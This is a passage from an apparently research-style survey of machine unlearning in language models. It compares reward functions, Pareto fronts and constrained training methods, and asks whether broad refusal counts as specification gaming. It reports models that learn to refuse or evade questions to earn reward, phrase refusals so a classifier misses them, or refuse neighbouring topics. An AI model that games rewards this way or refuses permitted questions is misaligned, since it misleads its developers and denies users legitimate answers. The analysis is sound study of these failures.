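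Xu, Qu and colleagues score individual words instead of whole replies. On forget questions, they reward words that express a refusal and penalize words that state the fact. On retain questions, they do the reverse. They found that scores fell most on the retain questions whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set. Sampling these closest questions more often during GRPO training raised the retain score from 65.3 to 71.1 and hardly changed the forget score. This supports the earlier explanation that damage spreads through similar representations, although this study also measured performance by word overlap.

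### A reward that only bans words

RULE and the word-level method reward refusals directly. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) instead reward replies that avoid names and phrases identifying the person to be forgotten. They had GPT-4 pick these out for each person, based on the model's own answers, and kept the 50 most descriptive. A reply scores 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise. Their method, PURGE, has no warm-up and no boundary questions, so the model can earn the reward by refusing, inventing an answer or changing the subject.

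They tested it on Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. On direct questions, word overlap with the right answers fell from 0.523 to 0.422 for the target and from 0.538 to 0.525 for neighbours. None of the twelve printed replies is a refusal. One gives King's first novel as *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Hemingway, and another gives the singer Marie Osmond's first single as "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses". The Osmond reply nearly reveals the answer, but a search for the exact title would miss it.

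Balbastre and colleagues reused PURGE's lists of banned phrases on another family of models, and some of those models did stop answering. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to forget ten famous people, including Karl Marx, Bruce Lee and Serena Williams. Each person had a separate model, trained once per setting on questions about that person, with no retain questions. A judge model then labelled the replies to 60 new questions about the same person. The refusal label also covers claims of ignorance, topic avoidance and general talk about AI policy.

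Before training, the median rate of refusal or avoidance was zero at every model size. After training with the banned-word reward and no warm-up, it was 1.000 for both the 0.5B and 1.5B models. The reward did not favour refusals, and training included no examples of them. This is the best evidence so far that optimisation can produce refusal or avoidance without the developer aiming for it.

The two studies may differ because they report on different kinds of questions. PURGE's printed questions ask for a single name, year or title, so a model can avoid the banned list by getting one word wrong. Balbastre and colleagues asked questions such as how the Industrial Revolution influenced Marx's views on capitalism. Refusing is easier than writing several sentences about that without using any of 50 banned phrases. The models also differ, so this is only a conjecture. Zaradoukas and colleagues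 tried PURGE on three Qwen2.5 models but reported no refusal rates.

### Four rewards compared

The larger Qwen models needed a warm-up before they could learn, so Balbastre and colleagues first trained them on replies that discuss a neighbouring topic without answering the question. They then compared four rewards. In the formulas, F is 1 if the reply contains no banned phrase and 0 otherwise, and P is an automatic classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is a refusal.

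- **Banned words:** r = F.
- **Anti-refusal:** r = 0.4F + 0.6F(1 − P).
- **Rubric:** r = 0 if the classifier detects a refusal. Otherwise, GPT-5.4-nano judges the reply. It scores 0 if it helps to answer the question, 0.1 if it centres on the person, at most 0.2 if it is evasive filler, 0.4 if it is uninformative, 0.6 if it is informative but unrelated, and 1 if it gives useful information about the broader topic.
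- **Refusal:** r = P.

The table shows the median share of replies with each label across the ten people, after a warm-up and training with each reward. "Leakage" means the reply revealed information about the person, and "broad help" means it gave useful information on the wider subject. A reply can have several labels.

| Reward | Label | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned words | Refusal or avoidance | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.733 | 0.183 |
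| | Leakage | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| | Broad help | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.600 | 0.958 |
| Anti-refusal | Refusal or avoidance | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.458 |
| | Leakage | 0.575 | 0.308 | 0.450 | 0.367 |
| | Broad help | 0.908 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| Rubric | Refusal or avoidance | 0.708 | 0.608 | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| | Leakage | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| | Broad help | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
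| Refusal | Refusal or avoidance | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| | Leakage | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| | Broad help | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.092 |

With the banned-word reward, the larger models refused less but revealed more. The 7B model avoided the listed phrases often enough to earn rewards, yet half of its replies still revealed facts about the person. Its lower refusal rate is therefore not evidence that larger models forget more selectively. The warm-up may also explain part of the trend, because after the warm-up alone the 0.5B model refused or avoided 40% of questions, whereas the 7B model avoided none. Results also varied widely between the ten people. For the middle half of them, the 7B model's rate of refusal or avoidance ranged from 7.5% to 55.8%.

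The anti-refusal formula still pushes a model towards refusing if the model rarely writes clean answers. An open refusal without banned phrases scores about 0.4, compared with 1 for a clean answer and 0 for an answer with a banned phrase. Without a warm-up, the 1.5B model ended up refusing or avoiding a median of 100% of questions.

It also learned to refuse in a way that the classifier counted as answering. Asked about Marx, it apologised, cited an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", and said that historical events could be controversial. The 7B model with the refusal reward gave an answer that the classifier counted as a refusal. Asked how Marlon Brando's acting technique had influenced film, it replied only "This method is transformative".

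RWKU's forget score alone does not show these differences. At 3B, all four rewards lowered the score, by 0.316 for banned words, 0.217 for anti-refusal, 0.218 for the rubric and 0.261 for refusal. Yet the models ranged from one that refused or avoided every question to one that refused or avoided about a third of them and leaked in almost half of its replies.

### Did the refusals reach other people?

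The audit by Balbastre and colleagues used only questions about the person to be forgotten. Refusing all of these questions is not over-refusal when the goal is to forget the whole person, so evidence of broad refusal has to come from questions about neighbours. RWKU provides only word-overlap scores for those questions. The next table shows the median change in that score compared with the original model.

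| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 0.000 | −0.028 | −0.027 | +0.010 |
| Banned words | −0.075 | −0.100 | −0.073 | −0.025 |
| Anti-refusal | −0.024 | −0.120 | −0.057 | −0.017 |
| Rubric | −0.055 | −0.049 | −0.100 | −0.024 |
| Refusal | −0.041 | −0.058 | −0.129 | +0.013 |

If the refusals had spread to all neighbours, the scores would have fallen almost to zero. Xu, Qu and colleagues report neighbour scores of about 0.42 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B after various kinds of unlearning, so changes of 0.02 at that size are small. The losses at 3B are more serious, and the refusal reward caused the largest one. But at 1.5B, the reward that discouraged refusals did the most damage. Neighbour losses do not follow refusal rates across the sizes, which is evidence against the strong claim that training tends to end in broad refusal.

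In some runs, the refusals did not carry over to other questions about the same person. The 1.5B model trained on banned words without a warm-up refused or avoided all the audit questions, yet its RWKU forget score fell by only 0.003. With the warm-up and the refusal reward, a model of the same size also refused every audit question, and its forget score fell by 0.024. A larger drop was possible, since the rubric reward lowered the score by 0.163.

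A likely reason is that the training and audit questions came from the same collection and were mostly long and open-ended, while RWKU's tests use single-fact or fill-in-the-blank questions. The models may have learned to refuse questions of a certain form. If so, the neighbour scores are less reassuring than they look, because RWKU's neighbour questions are also short. A model that refused every long question about anyone's influence on history could still do well on them. Swapping the names in the audit questions, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues did for training, would show whether this had happened.

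### Changing the subject instead of refusing

The rubric reward gave the best results in the audit, with almost no leakage and useful information in nearly every reply, partly because of the warm-up. Balbastre and colleagues wrote the warm-up examples by telling a model to move to "a safe adjacent broad topic", to leave out every distinctive detail in the question, and not to refuse. They stopped the warm-up once more than 10% of sampled replies earned the rubric's top score, so the models had already learned to give the kind of reply that the rubric scores highly. Without the warm-up, the rubric reward produced usable training runs for only five of the ten people at 0.5B, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show that the rubric reward would do best from a neutral starting point.

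The models are also deliberately trained to avoid the topic. When asked what martial art Bruce Lee created, the 7B model wrote about taekwondo, karate in Hollywood and Jackie Chan, with some doubtful details, and received full marks. The judge in the audit labelled between 61% and 83% of the rubric-trained models' replies as refusal or avoidance, even though nearly all of them also contained useful information.

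For questions about the person to be forgotten, giving background information is arguably better than answering "I don't know", because the user at least learns something. But a user who asks about Bruce Lee may think the model misunderstood if it changes the subject without saying so. A better reply would admit that the model cannot discuss Lee and then offer the background. The rubric reward probably discourages this, since any reply the classifier labels a refusal scores zero.

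Little evidence supports the rubric as a remedy for refusing too broadly. Training with it included no neighbour questions, so nothing taught the model when to stop changing the subject. The rubric lowered neighbour scores slightly less than the banned-word reward did at three of the four sizes, but more at 3B. On TriviaQA, which has nothing to do with the ten people, the rubric-trained models had the lowest scores of the four groups at every size. At 7B, the score was 0.428 after the warm-up and 0.328 after training with the rubric, while MMLU stayed at about 0.75. The drop could mean that the model had begun to evade ordinary trivia questions. It could also mean that its replies had become longer, because the rubric favours long replies and extra words lower the TriviaQA score even when the answer is correct.

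No one has yet run the audit on neighbour questions, so it is unclear whether the rubric reward teaches the model to change the subject only when asked about the target or also when asked about neighbours. The second outcome would be the same shortcut in a politer form. Combining the rubric for questions about the target with RULE's reward for boundary questions would at least reward the model for telling the two apart.

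## What a Pareto front of forgetting and utility shows and hides

A developer who rewards a model both for forgetting and for answering neighbour questions has to decide how many needless refusals one prevented leak is worth. Many unlearning researchers put off that decision by plotting forgetting against utility and looking for the models with the best trade-offs.

### Dominance and weighted sums

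One model *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every measured objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* of a group of models contains those that no other model in the group dominates. These definitions are standard in multi-objective reinforcement learning and apply equally well to unlearned models.

Whether a model is on the Pareto front depends on which models and objectives the developer compares. Adding a better model can remove it from the front, while adding an objective can bring a dominated model onto the front if that model does best on the new objective. A new objective can remove a model only if another model tied with it on all the old ones. So a model that refuses every neighbour question but forgets more than all its rivals stays on the front, no matter how many tests of neighbour knowledge the developer adds.

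*Scalarisation* combines the objectives into one number, usually a weighted sum like the toy score or the training loss. If every weight is positive, the model with the best sum is on the front. But a model on the front need not have the best sum, as three invented models show.

| Model | Forgetting | Neighbour utility |
|---|---|---|
| Broad refuser | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Barely changed | 0.10 | 0.95 |
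| Selective but imperfect | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of these models dominates another, so all three are on the front. If forgetting has weight w and neighbour utility has weight 1 − w, the broad refuser scores 0.10 + 0.85w, the barely changed model 0.95 − 0.85w, and the selective model 0.50. The broad refuser beats the selective model whenever w is above 0.47, and the barely changed model beats it whenever w is below 0.53. These ranges cover every value of w, so the selective model never has the highest score. On a plot, it lies below the straight line between the other two, in a non-convex part of the front. If it scored 0.60 on both objectives, it would lie above the line and have the highest score for any w between about 0.41 and 0.59.

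A developer could still pick the selective model by using other rules. One is to require a neighbour utility of at least 0.40 and choose the qualifying model that forgets the most. Another is to rank the models by harmonic mean, which is 0.50 for the selective model and 0.18 for each of the others.

Sending half of all requests to the broad refuser and half to the barely changed model would average 0.525 on both objectives. On these scores, the mixture would dominate the selective model, but anyone who wanted the forgotten fact could get it by asking a few times.

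The example does not prove that training with a fixed λ must miss selective models, because training minimises losses rather than these scores, and a front that is non-convex in the scores can be convex in the losses. This change in shape does not affect dominance, which depends only on the order of the models on each axis.

### A dominance example with real models

Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which made Llama 3 forget 20 real people, shows how much the choice of axes matters. Their forgetting score is one minus the average of five measures of how much of the old answer remains, including word overlap and the answer's probability. The table leaves out two NPO models and one gradient ascent model, which do worse than others on all three axes.

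| Method | Forgetting | MMLU | Neighbour utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3040 | 0.6384 | 0.6145 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain loss | 0.8969 | 0.5880 | 0.2436 |
| DPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.8574 | 0.6216 | 0.0000 |
| DPO, KL retain loss | 0.8624 | 0.6200 | 0.0000 |
| "I don't know", ordinary retain loss | 0.8210 | 0.6248 | 0.0000 |
| "I don't know", answer preservation | 0.8244 | 0.6204 | 0.5311 |
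| Maximum entropy, ordinary retain loss | 0.9312 | 0.6248 | 0.4901 |

If the last row is left out and the models are compared only on forgetting and MMLU, DPO with the ordinary retain loss dominates "I don't know" training with answer preservation. All three models with a neighbour utility of zero are then on the front, and the only refusal-trained model that still answers neighbour questions is off it. Dominance ignores the size of a difference, and the MMLU gap between the DPO model and the answer-preservation model is only 0.0012, or about 17 of the exam's 14,000 questions, so it could easily be chance.

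With neighbour utility as a third axis, DPO no longer dominates answer preservation. The three broad refusers are still on the front because each is slightly better on some axis, so a developer has to decide how much neighbours matter. If forgetting and MMLU share the remaining weight equally, answer preservation beats DPO with the ordinary retain loss once neighbour utility has only about 3% of the total.

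Adding the last row back removes the broad refusers from the front. That row is the maximum-entropy method, which makes all next tokens equally likely on forget questions and includes no refusals. It dominates every other unlearned model on forgetting and MMLU alone, and every one except answer preservation on all three axes. Omitting the third axis therefore hid the broad refusal without making it the best choice. A developer who saw only the first two columns would have picked this fairly selective model if it had been a candidate.

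The forgetting score may also have put models that refuse at a disadvantage. Training on "I don't know" hardly changes the probability of the old answer, which is one of the score's five measures. The score also leaves out the measure of repetitive text that Yuan and colleagues include in neighbour utility, so it did not penalise the maximum-entropy model for writing gibberish about the forgotten people. Adding an axis for readable replies would probably put some of the models that refuse back on the front.

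### RULE's claim of Pareto optimality

The title of the paper on RULE, the reinforcement-learning method with boundary questions, includes the phrase "Forget-retain Pareto Optimality". We can check whether RULE achieves this using the main results on RWKU, where a lower forget score and a higher retain score are better. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities.

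| Method | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 64.2 |
| RULE with PPO | 27.4 | 73.9 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO with ordinary retain loss | 47.0 | 79.5 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary retain loss | 68.8 | 81.4 |

No baseline dominates any version of RULE. RULE doesn't dominate the baselines in the table either, since they all have higher retain scores, so they are also Pareto-optimal. The only model in the table that is off the front is RULE with GRPO, because the PPO version is slightly better on both axes. If we add the naturalness of the replies as a third axis, GRPO is also on the front, since it scores 89.1 and PPO scores 86.0.

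Zhang, Jin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that RULE has the largest area under its Pareto front. They plot one minus the forget score against the retain score and draw a front for each method. RULE's area is still the largest when they drop all points below a minimum retain score, at every minimum they try from 0.4 to 0.7.

The cut-off can exclude a model that dominance would keep. The version of RULE without proper boundary questions had a forget score of 19.9, lower than any model in the table, so it would count as Pareto-optimal. But its retain score was only 23.6, so a minimum of 0.4 excludes it.

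The areas are harder to interpret. Zhang, Jin and colleagues do not give a formula for them. They report that the areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO fall to zero once the minimum retain score reaches 0.6, yet both methods kept retain scores above 75 out of 100 in the main results. Perhaps too few points were left to enclose an area. The baselines used the settings from the original RWKU paper. A method's full front would include other learning rates and values of λ, so the curves show only that RULE beat these particular runs.

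The paper's theoretical argument addresses broad refusal more directly. It adds the probability of failing to refuse a forget question to the probability of wrongly refusing a question the model should answer, and derives upper bounds on this sum for RULE and for supervised training on refusals. Because the supervised training has no retain data, its bound assumes the worst case, in which the model refuses everything it should answer. A lower upper bound does not prove that the sum itself is lower, and the worst-case assumption would not apply to supervised training with a good retain set.

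### A search over loss functions

Comparing a few hand-designed methods cannot show where stronger optimisation would lead. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) used a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to generate the loss functions. Each search began with 10 losses, written as short programs. The researchers trained a model with each loss, kept the best five and generated five variations on each. They then kept the best three of those variations and generated ten more on each, making 65 losses in total. The language model also set the length of training, and it was given the earlier results before it generated variations. The selection score weighted utility and forgetting equally, like the toy score. On TOFU, three of the nine utility measurements come from questions about the remaining invented authors.

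The table shows word overlap with the right answers, which should be low for the forgotten authors and high for everything else. The two parts used different Llama models.

| Authors to forget | Model | Forgotten authors | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Original | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 10 | Retrained | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
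| 10 | Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 10 | NPO | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 10 | EvoMU | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 20 | Original | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 20 | Retrained | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 20 | SimNPO, tuned | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 20 | EvoMU | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The result with 10 authors to forget is evidence against the strong claim that optimisers tend to end in broad refusal. The search would have kept a loss that made the model forget perfectly by refusing widely, if that loss had scored best. Instead, the model trained with the winning loss kept a word overlap of 0.90 on the other invented authors, so it could have refused only a few questions about them. In five repeats with different random seeds, utility stayed between 0.61 and 0.65.

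The search space limits what we can infer, because each loss could use only the probabilities of the listed answers under the trained and original models. No loss could include a refusal, so the search could not find "I don't know" training, DPO or answer preservation. Although no loss directly trained the model to refuse, refusals could still have appeared as a side effect of suppressing answers, as they did with the banned-word reward.

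The test also favoured selective forgetting. TOFU's neighbour questions come from the retain set, so the overlap of 0.90 is weak evidence about new ones. The retain questions also counted towards the score, and based on the toy case, a selective model should win when they do. A stricter test of the strong claim would leave neighbours out of the score and measure them only afterwards.

The search on WMDP came closer to this, since MMLU was its only measure of utility. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing, while MMLU fell from 65% to 53%. But Batorski and Swoboda did not score ordinary biology separately, so we can't tell whether the damage was concentrated there.

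With 20 authors to forget, the winner lost about a quarter of its word overlap on other invented authors and on real authors, but almost none on world facts. This would be expected if the model had begun to avoid questions about writers, but wrong answers would produce the same pattern. Utility, the harmonic mean of nine measurements, fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. Several of the measurements are only about 0.5 even in the original model, and these low values dominate the mean, so a fall from 0.79 to 0.60 in one of the higher measurements barely changes it.

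The equal-weight score also rewards forgetting beyond what retraining would achieve. Batorski and Swoboda tried 48 settings of SimNPO on this task, and the one in the table is close to the retrained model on every column. They conclude that even the best settings remain well below EvoMU overall. But if forgetting is the average of the scores for word overlap and probability, the retrained model scores only about 0.67 overall, compared with 0.78 for EvoMU. The score is higher for a model whose replies share no words with the old answer than for one that guesses as though it had never seen the author.

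It is also doubtful that the search found a better kind of loss. The winner for 10 authors was

L = 1.2 · E_F[log p_θ(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)] + E_R[log p_ref(y | x) − log p_θ(y | x)],

with log-probabilities averaged over the tokens of each answer. Batorski and Swoboda describe the original model's probabilities, p_ref, as a stable anchor. But these are constants, so they disappear from the gradient. What remains is gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss and a λ of about 0.83. The gradient ascent baseline in the table has the same basic form, yet its overlap on other invented authors was 0.42 instead of 0.90. The gap must come mostly from the weight, the length of training and similar settings. In a separate search that fixed training at 10 passes through the data, the winner's overlap was only 0.66. (The loss above used seven.) Where unlearning ends up seems to depend at least as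 much on when the developer stops as on the formula.

### Replacing the fixed weight

Three recent methods change how the two losses combine during training. They differ in which goal takes priority.

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, set a limit on the retain loss. This is the method that Peleg and colleagues tested under the name PDU. It solves

minimise L_F(θ) subject to L_R(θ) ≤ (1 + α) · L_R(original model),

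where L_F and L_R are the forget and retain losses and α is the tolerated increase. In practice, training minimises L_F + λL_R and adjusts λ as it goes. When the retain loss is above the limit, λ rises. When it is below, λ falls, possibly to zero, and training concentrates on forgetting. The forget loss has the same aim as in the maximum-entropy method.

On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, this method gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the best forgetting score (0.960) and the best utility (0.725) of the six methods tested. On MUSE's news articles, it forgot the most with a 7-billion-parameter model but had the lowest retain score, 0.397, compared with 0.555 before unlearning. With a 13-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent with a retain loss narrowly dominated it. All the baselines used a fixed λ of 1, so the comparison does not show whether a well-chosen fixed weight would have done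 as well.

The retain score could fall this far because the limit applies to the average loss on the retain examples used in training, not to the test score. For the same reason, the limit does not prevent refusals. In the earlier example of a 20-token answer, suppose every token of every retain answer starts with a probability of 0.95. If the first token's probability falls to 0.3 and a refusal becomes slightly more likely than the answer, the loss on that answer roughly doubles. With α = 0.1, the model could start refusing about 9% of the retain questions and still meet the limit. With α = 1, it could refuse almost 90%.

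Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, work on each training step instead. Let g_F be the gradient of the forget loss and g_R that of the retain loss. If a step along g_F would raise the retain loss, which happens when the inner product ⟨g_F, g_R⟩ is negative, they replace g_F with

g_F − (⟨g_F, g_R⟩ / ‖g_R‖²) · g_R.

This removes the part of the step that conflicts with retention, so a small enough step does not raise the retain loss. Because one batch of retain examples gives a noisy estimate of g_R, the method uses a running average over recent batches.

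Adding this correction improved both forgetting and utility for all five methods tested on TOFU. For a Llama model trained to forget 10 authors with gradient ascent, the logarithm of TOFU's forgetting score rose from −16.93 to −3.52, where 0 would mean that the test detects no difference from a retrained model. Because the correction improved both objectives at once, the uncorrected models were not on the Pareto front. Some of the seemingly unavoidable trade-off between forgetting and utility therefore comes from inefficient training.

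Wang and colleagues warn that the retain data may not represent everything a model should keep. In TOFU, that data covers only other invented authors, while the real aim is to preserve knowledge across many fields. The correction can protect a question outside the retain set only if that question shares gradients with questions in the set.

Forgetting comes first in the method of Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *BLUR*. They argue that when a law requires removal, incomplete forgetting is unacceptable, and that a weighted sum cannot express this priority. Their problem has two levels:

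minimise L_R(θ) over those θ that minimise L_F(θ).

Each step of Reisizadeh and colleagues' method follows the full forget gradient and adds only the part of the retain gradient that is perpendicular to it. The correction by Wang and colleagues reverses the roles of the two gradients. On MUSE's news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues report improvements of 19% in forgetting and 11.7% in utility over the best earlier methods.

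Their case against weighted sums is weaker than they suggest. In their example, the lower level minimises |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is smallest at every θ from −1 to 1. The upper level then minimises (θ − 2)² over that range, which gives θ = 1. They say that the weighted sum (θ − 2)² + λ(|θ − 1| + |θ + 1|) is not equivalent for an arbitrary λ. But any λ of 1 or more also gives θ = 1, so the example shows only that the weight has to be large enough.

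A rule that puts forgetting first could make broad refusal more likely. Applied strictly to the three invented models, it picks the broad refuser, which has the best forgetting score (0.95), because neighbour utility would matter only in a tie. In the toy case, the rule gives forgetting all the weight, so a selective model with even one leak loses to a model that refuses every neighbour question. A limit on lost neighbour utility would favour the selective model instead. Real training never reaches the exact minimum of the forget loss, so the danger is smaller in practice, but nobody seems to have measured it.

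Like the ordinary retain loss, all three methods protect the probability of the right answers in the retain set. None of them directly limits refusals on neighbour questions, whereas answer preservation and RULE's reward for boundary questions penalise such refusals. Entesari and colleagues say that their framework accepts many other losses, so a developer could combine the two approaches by minimising leakage while keeping the average probability of a refusal on neighbour questions below, say, 5%. The developer would still have to choose those questions, and the limit would not cover any kind of neighbour question left out.

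## Whether broad refusal is specification gaming

A developer whose model refuses every question about horror novels may conclude that it is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The right fix depends on whether that conclusion is correct. If refusing neighbour questions raises the score, the developer should change the score. If refusals have only spread from the questions where the developer wanted them, the score may already favour a better model, and the problem is in the training examples or the method.

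### A definition and two models

Many researchers say "reward hacking" for the same thing, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. (A later version of the title has "reward gaming" instead.) They compare a *proxy* reward, which guides the optimisation, with the *true* reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average proxy and true rewards of a model π. The two rewards are *hackable* if the models under consideration include some π and π′ with

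J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

π′ scores better, but the designer would prefer π. The toy case contains such a pair. Suppose neighbour questions make up 2% of the developer's utility test but should make up 20%.

| Model | Proxy (2% neighbours) | True reward (20% neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective but imperfect | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| Broad refuser | 0.990 | 0.900 |

A tie in proxy scores doesn't meet the definition, which requires a reversal. The two models would tie if both forgot the topic perfectly and the test had no neighbour questions. The objective would then be *underspecified*, meaning that it allows broad refusal without rewarding it.

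In practice, a tie on the proxy is rarely harmless. If the selective model leaks on even one forget question in a thousand, the broad refuser scores higher on the proxy, although the developer still prefers the selective model. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of models includes every possible mixture of behaviours, two rewards can avoid being hackable only if they rank all models identically or one of them gives every model the same score.

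They also give a rule of thumb that leaving things out of a reward is safe when, roughly, all of them together matter less than any one thing the reward includes. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though two clean rooms are better than one. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, a worse result can never score higher than a better one. An unlearning score that leaves out hundreds of neighbour questions but counts every leak is far from meeting the rule's condition.

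Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, since training may never reach the models that would exploit it. Their definition describes a pair of rewards, so it cannot establish whether hacking occurred in a given training run. A reasonable test for that is whether refusing the questions at issue helped the model score better than the alternatives that training could have reached.

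### Shortcut learning and over-generalisation

Broad refusal can have causes that fail this test. One is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a cue that works on the training data but not elsewhere. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans. It had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The unlearned model that reacted to the word "Challenger" in any sense made a similar mistake.

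In *over-generalisation*, the model has learned the intended response but gives it in too many cases. A model trained to refuse questions about King may also refuse questions about Rowling because it represents the two in similar ways. This can happen even if training never rewarded the model for refusing questions about Rowling.

Rogero counts the pneumonia detector as reward hacking, arguing that any proxy can be hacked. This fits the formal definition, because accuracy on the training scans is a proxy for accuracy on all scans. But then almost every failure to generalise is reward hacking, and the term no longer helps a developer decide what to repair. It seems better to keep "gaming" for behaviour that the score favoured.

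### When the developer trains for refusals and they spread

By that test, most of the over-refusal after "I don't know" training is not gaming. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to forget ten of TOFU's authors, it also stopped answering questions about the other authors, even though the retain set included those questions. Each of these extra refusals raised the training loss slightly, so a model that refused only the questions about the ten authors and answered the rest well would have had a lower loss. Training failed to produce the selective refusal that the objective rewarded. For neighbour questions outside the retain set, refusing had no direct effect on the loss.

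A critic could reply that training is only one of the optimisers involved. Developers also optimise when they try several methods and settings and keep the best, and Skalse and colleagues' definition covers any search that tends towards higher proxy scores. In the LoRA experiment on real people, a developer who picked the model with the best average on general benchmarks would have produced the reversal that the definition describes.

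This objection seems right. The refusals spread by over-generalisation, and a poor test then selected the resulting model. Better neighbour questions in the test would fix only the selection, while the answer-preservation loss would address the training.

### When the reward has no term for refusal

The banned-word reward is a much clearer case of gaming. Balbastre and colleagues wanted useful answers about the wider subject, and they classify the near-total refusal or avoidance by their two smaller models as reward hacking.

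A reward can favour refusal even when the developer would prefer an answer, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each sentence of a useful answer about Marx has a 5% chance of containing a banned phrase. A five-sentence answer avoids them all 77% of the time, so it earns an average reward of 0.77, while a one-line refusal earns 1. If the developer values a clean, useful answer at 1, a refusal at 0.4 and a leak at 0, then answering is worth 0.77 to the developer on average and refusing is worth 0.4. Balbastre and colleagues found that runs with this reward generally produced less text, which they attribute to a model needing few words to omit something or refuse.

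*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates *reward gaming*, where an agent exploits a mistake in the reward, from *reward tampering*, where it interferes with how the reward is computed. Refusal under a word ban is reward gaming, as are the replies that the refusal classifier misclassified, because the model doesn't interfere with the scoring process in either case.

However, a serious objection to extending this verdict to *broad* refusal is that all the training questions were about the person to be forgotten. The model was rewarded for refusing questions about Marx, but it could not have been rewarded for refusing questions about Hegel, because training included none. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the term "hitchhikers" for traits that training selects although the reward does not explicitly target them, and treats them as separate from reward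 hacking.

The refusals on questions about Marx count as specification gaming, because the reward targeted banned phrases and the models earned it by refusing. Applying the term to all the refusals goes too far, since any refusals about Hegel would be side effects of learning to refuse questions about Marx. The word-overlap scores for neighbouring topics did not show refusals spreading to all of them, so the experiment demonstrates gaming on the target topic but leaves open how far the refusals spread.

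*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests that refusals might spread because training compresses different kinds of dissatisfaction into one signal, which doesn't show why a reply scored poorly. A reward of 0 for an answer about Marx could mean that the phrase was wrong, that the person was off limits, or that the model should not have tried to answer. This hypothesis is untested, and the paper suggests that the remedy may be a structural change in how training represents the reward. For unlearning, a simpler remedy is to include matched questions about other people and reward answers to them, which rules out the reading that the model should not try to answer.

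### When the developer wants the whole topic refused

A developer may want the model to refuse all requests about a person or about enhancing a pathogen. Balbastre and colleagues accept that some deployments may require refusal. In that case the true reward also favours the model that refuses, so there is no reversal, and it would be a mistake to call the refusal gaming, however broad it looks to a user.

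But such a model may still game the *forgetting* part of the objective. If the law requires the developer to remove the knowledge itself, a test that checks only for the old answers wrongly scores a model that knows everything and refuses above one that has lost nearly all of the knowledge but sometimes guesses right. Refusal is therefore benign only when the real goal is to withhold the answers. Even then, neighbour questions matter, because a ban on pathogen enhancement still leaves most of virology for the model to answer.

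### Systems that scored well by doing little

Refusal also resembles some older cases in which a system avoided a penalty by not acting. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes a program that learned to play Nintendo games. The program used a recording of a person playing to identify which numbers in the console's memory went up as the game went well, then searched for button presses that raised them. It played Tetris badly, and just before the pieces reached the top, it paused the game indefinitely.

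The program's pausing is like refusing to answer a question about Marx to avoid a banned phrase. It is less like refusing to answer a question about Hegel, because the program searched ahead from its current position and paused where that avoided a loss, rather than learning a habit of pausing that spread to games it could have won.

Penalties for side effects can produce a similar result by a different route. To stop an agent from breaking things while it works, a designer can have it maximise

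R − λD,

where R is the reward for the task, D measures how much the agent changes its surroundings compared with doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Doing nothing scores 0. A plan with R = 10 and D = 4 scores less than that as soon as λ exceeds 2.5, so if λ is too large for every available plan, the best agent stays idle.

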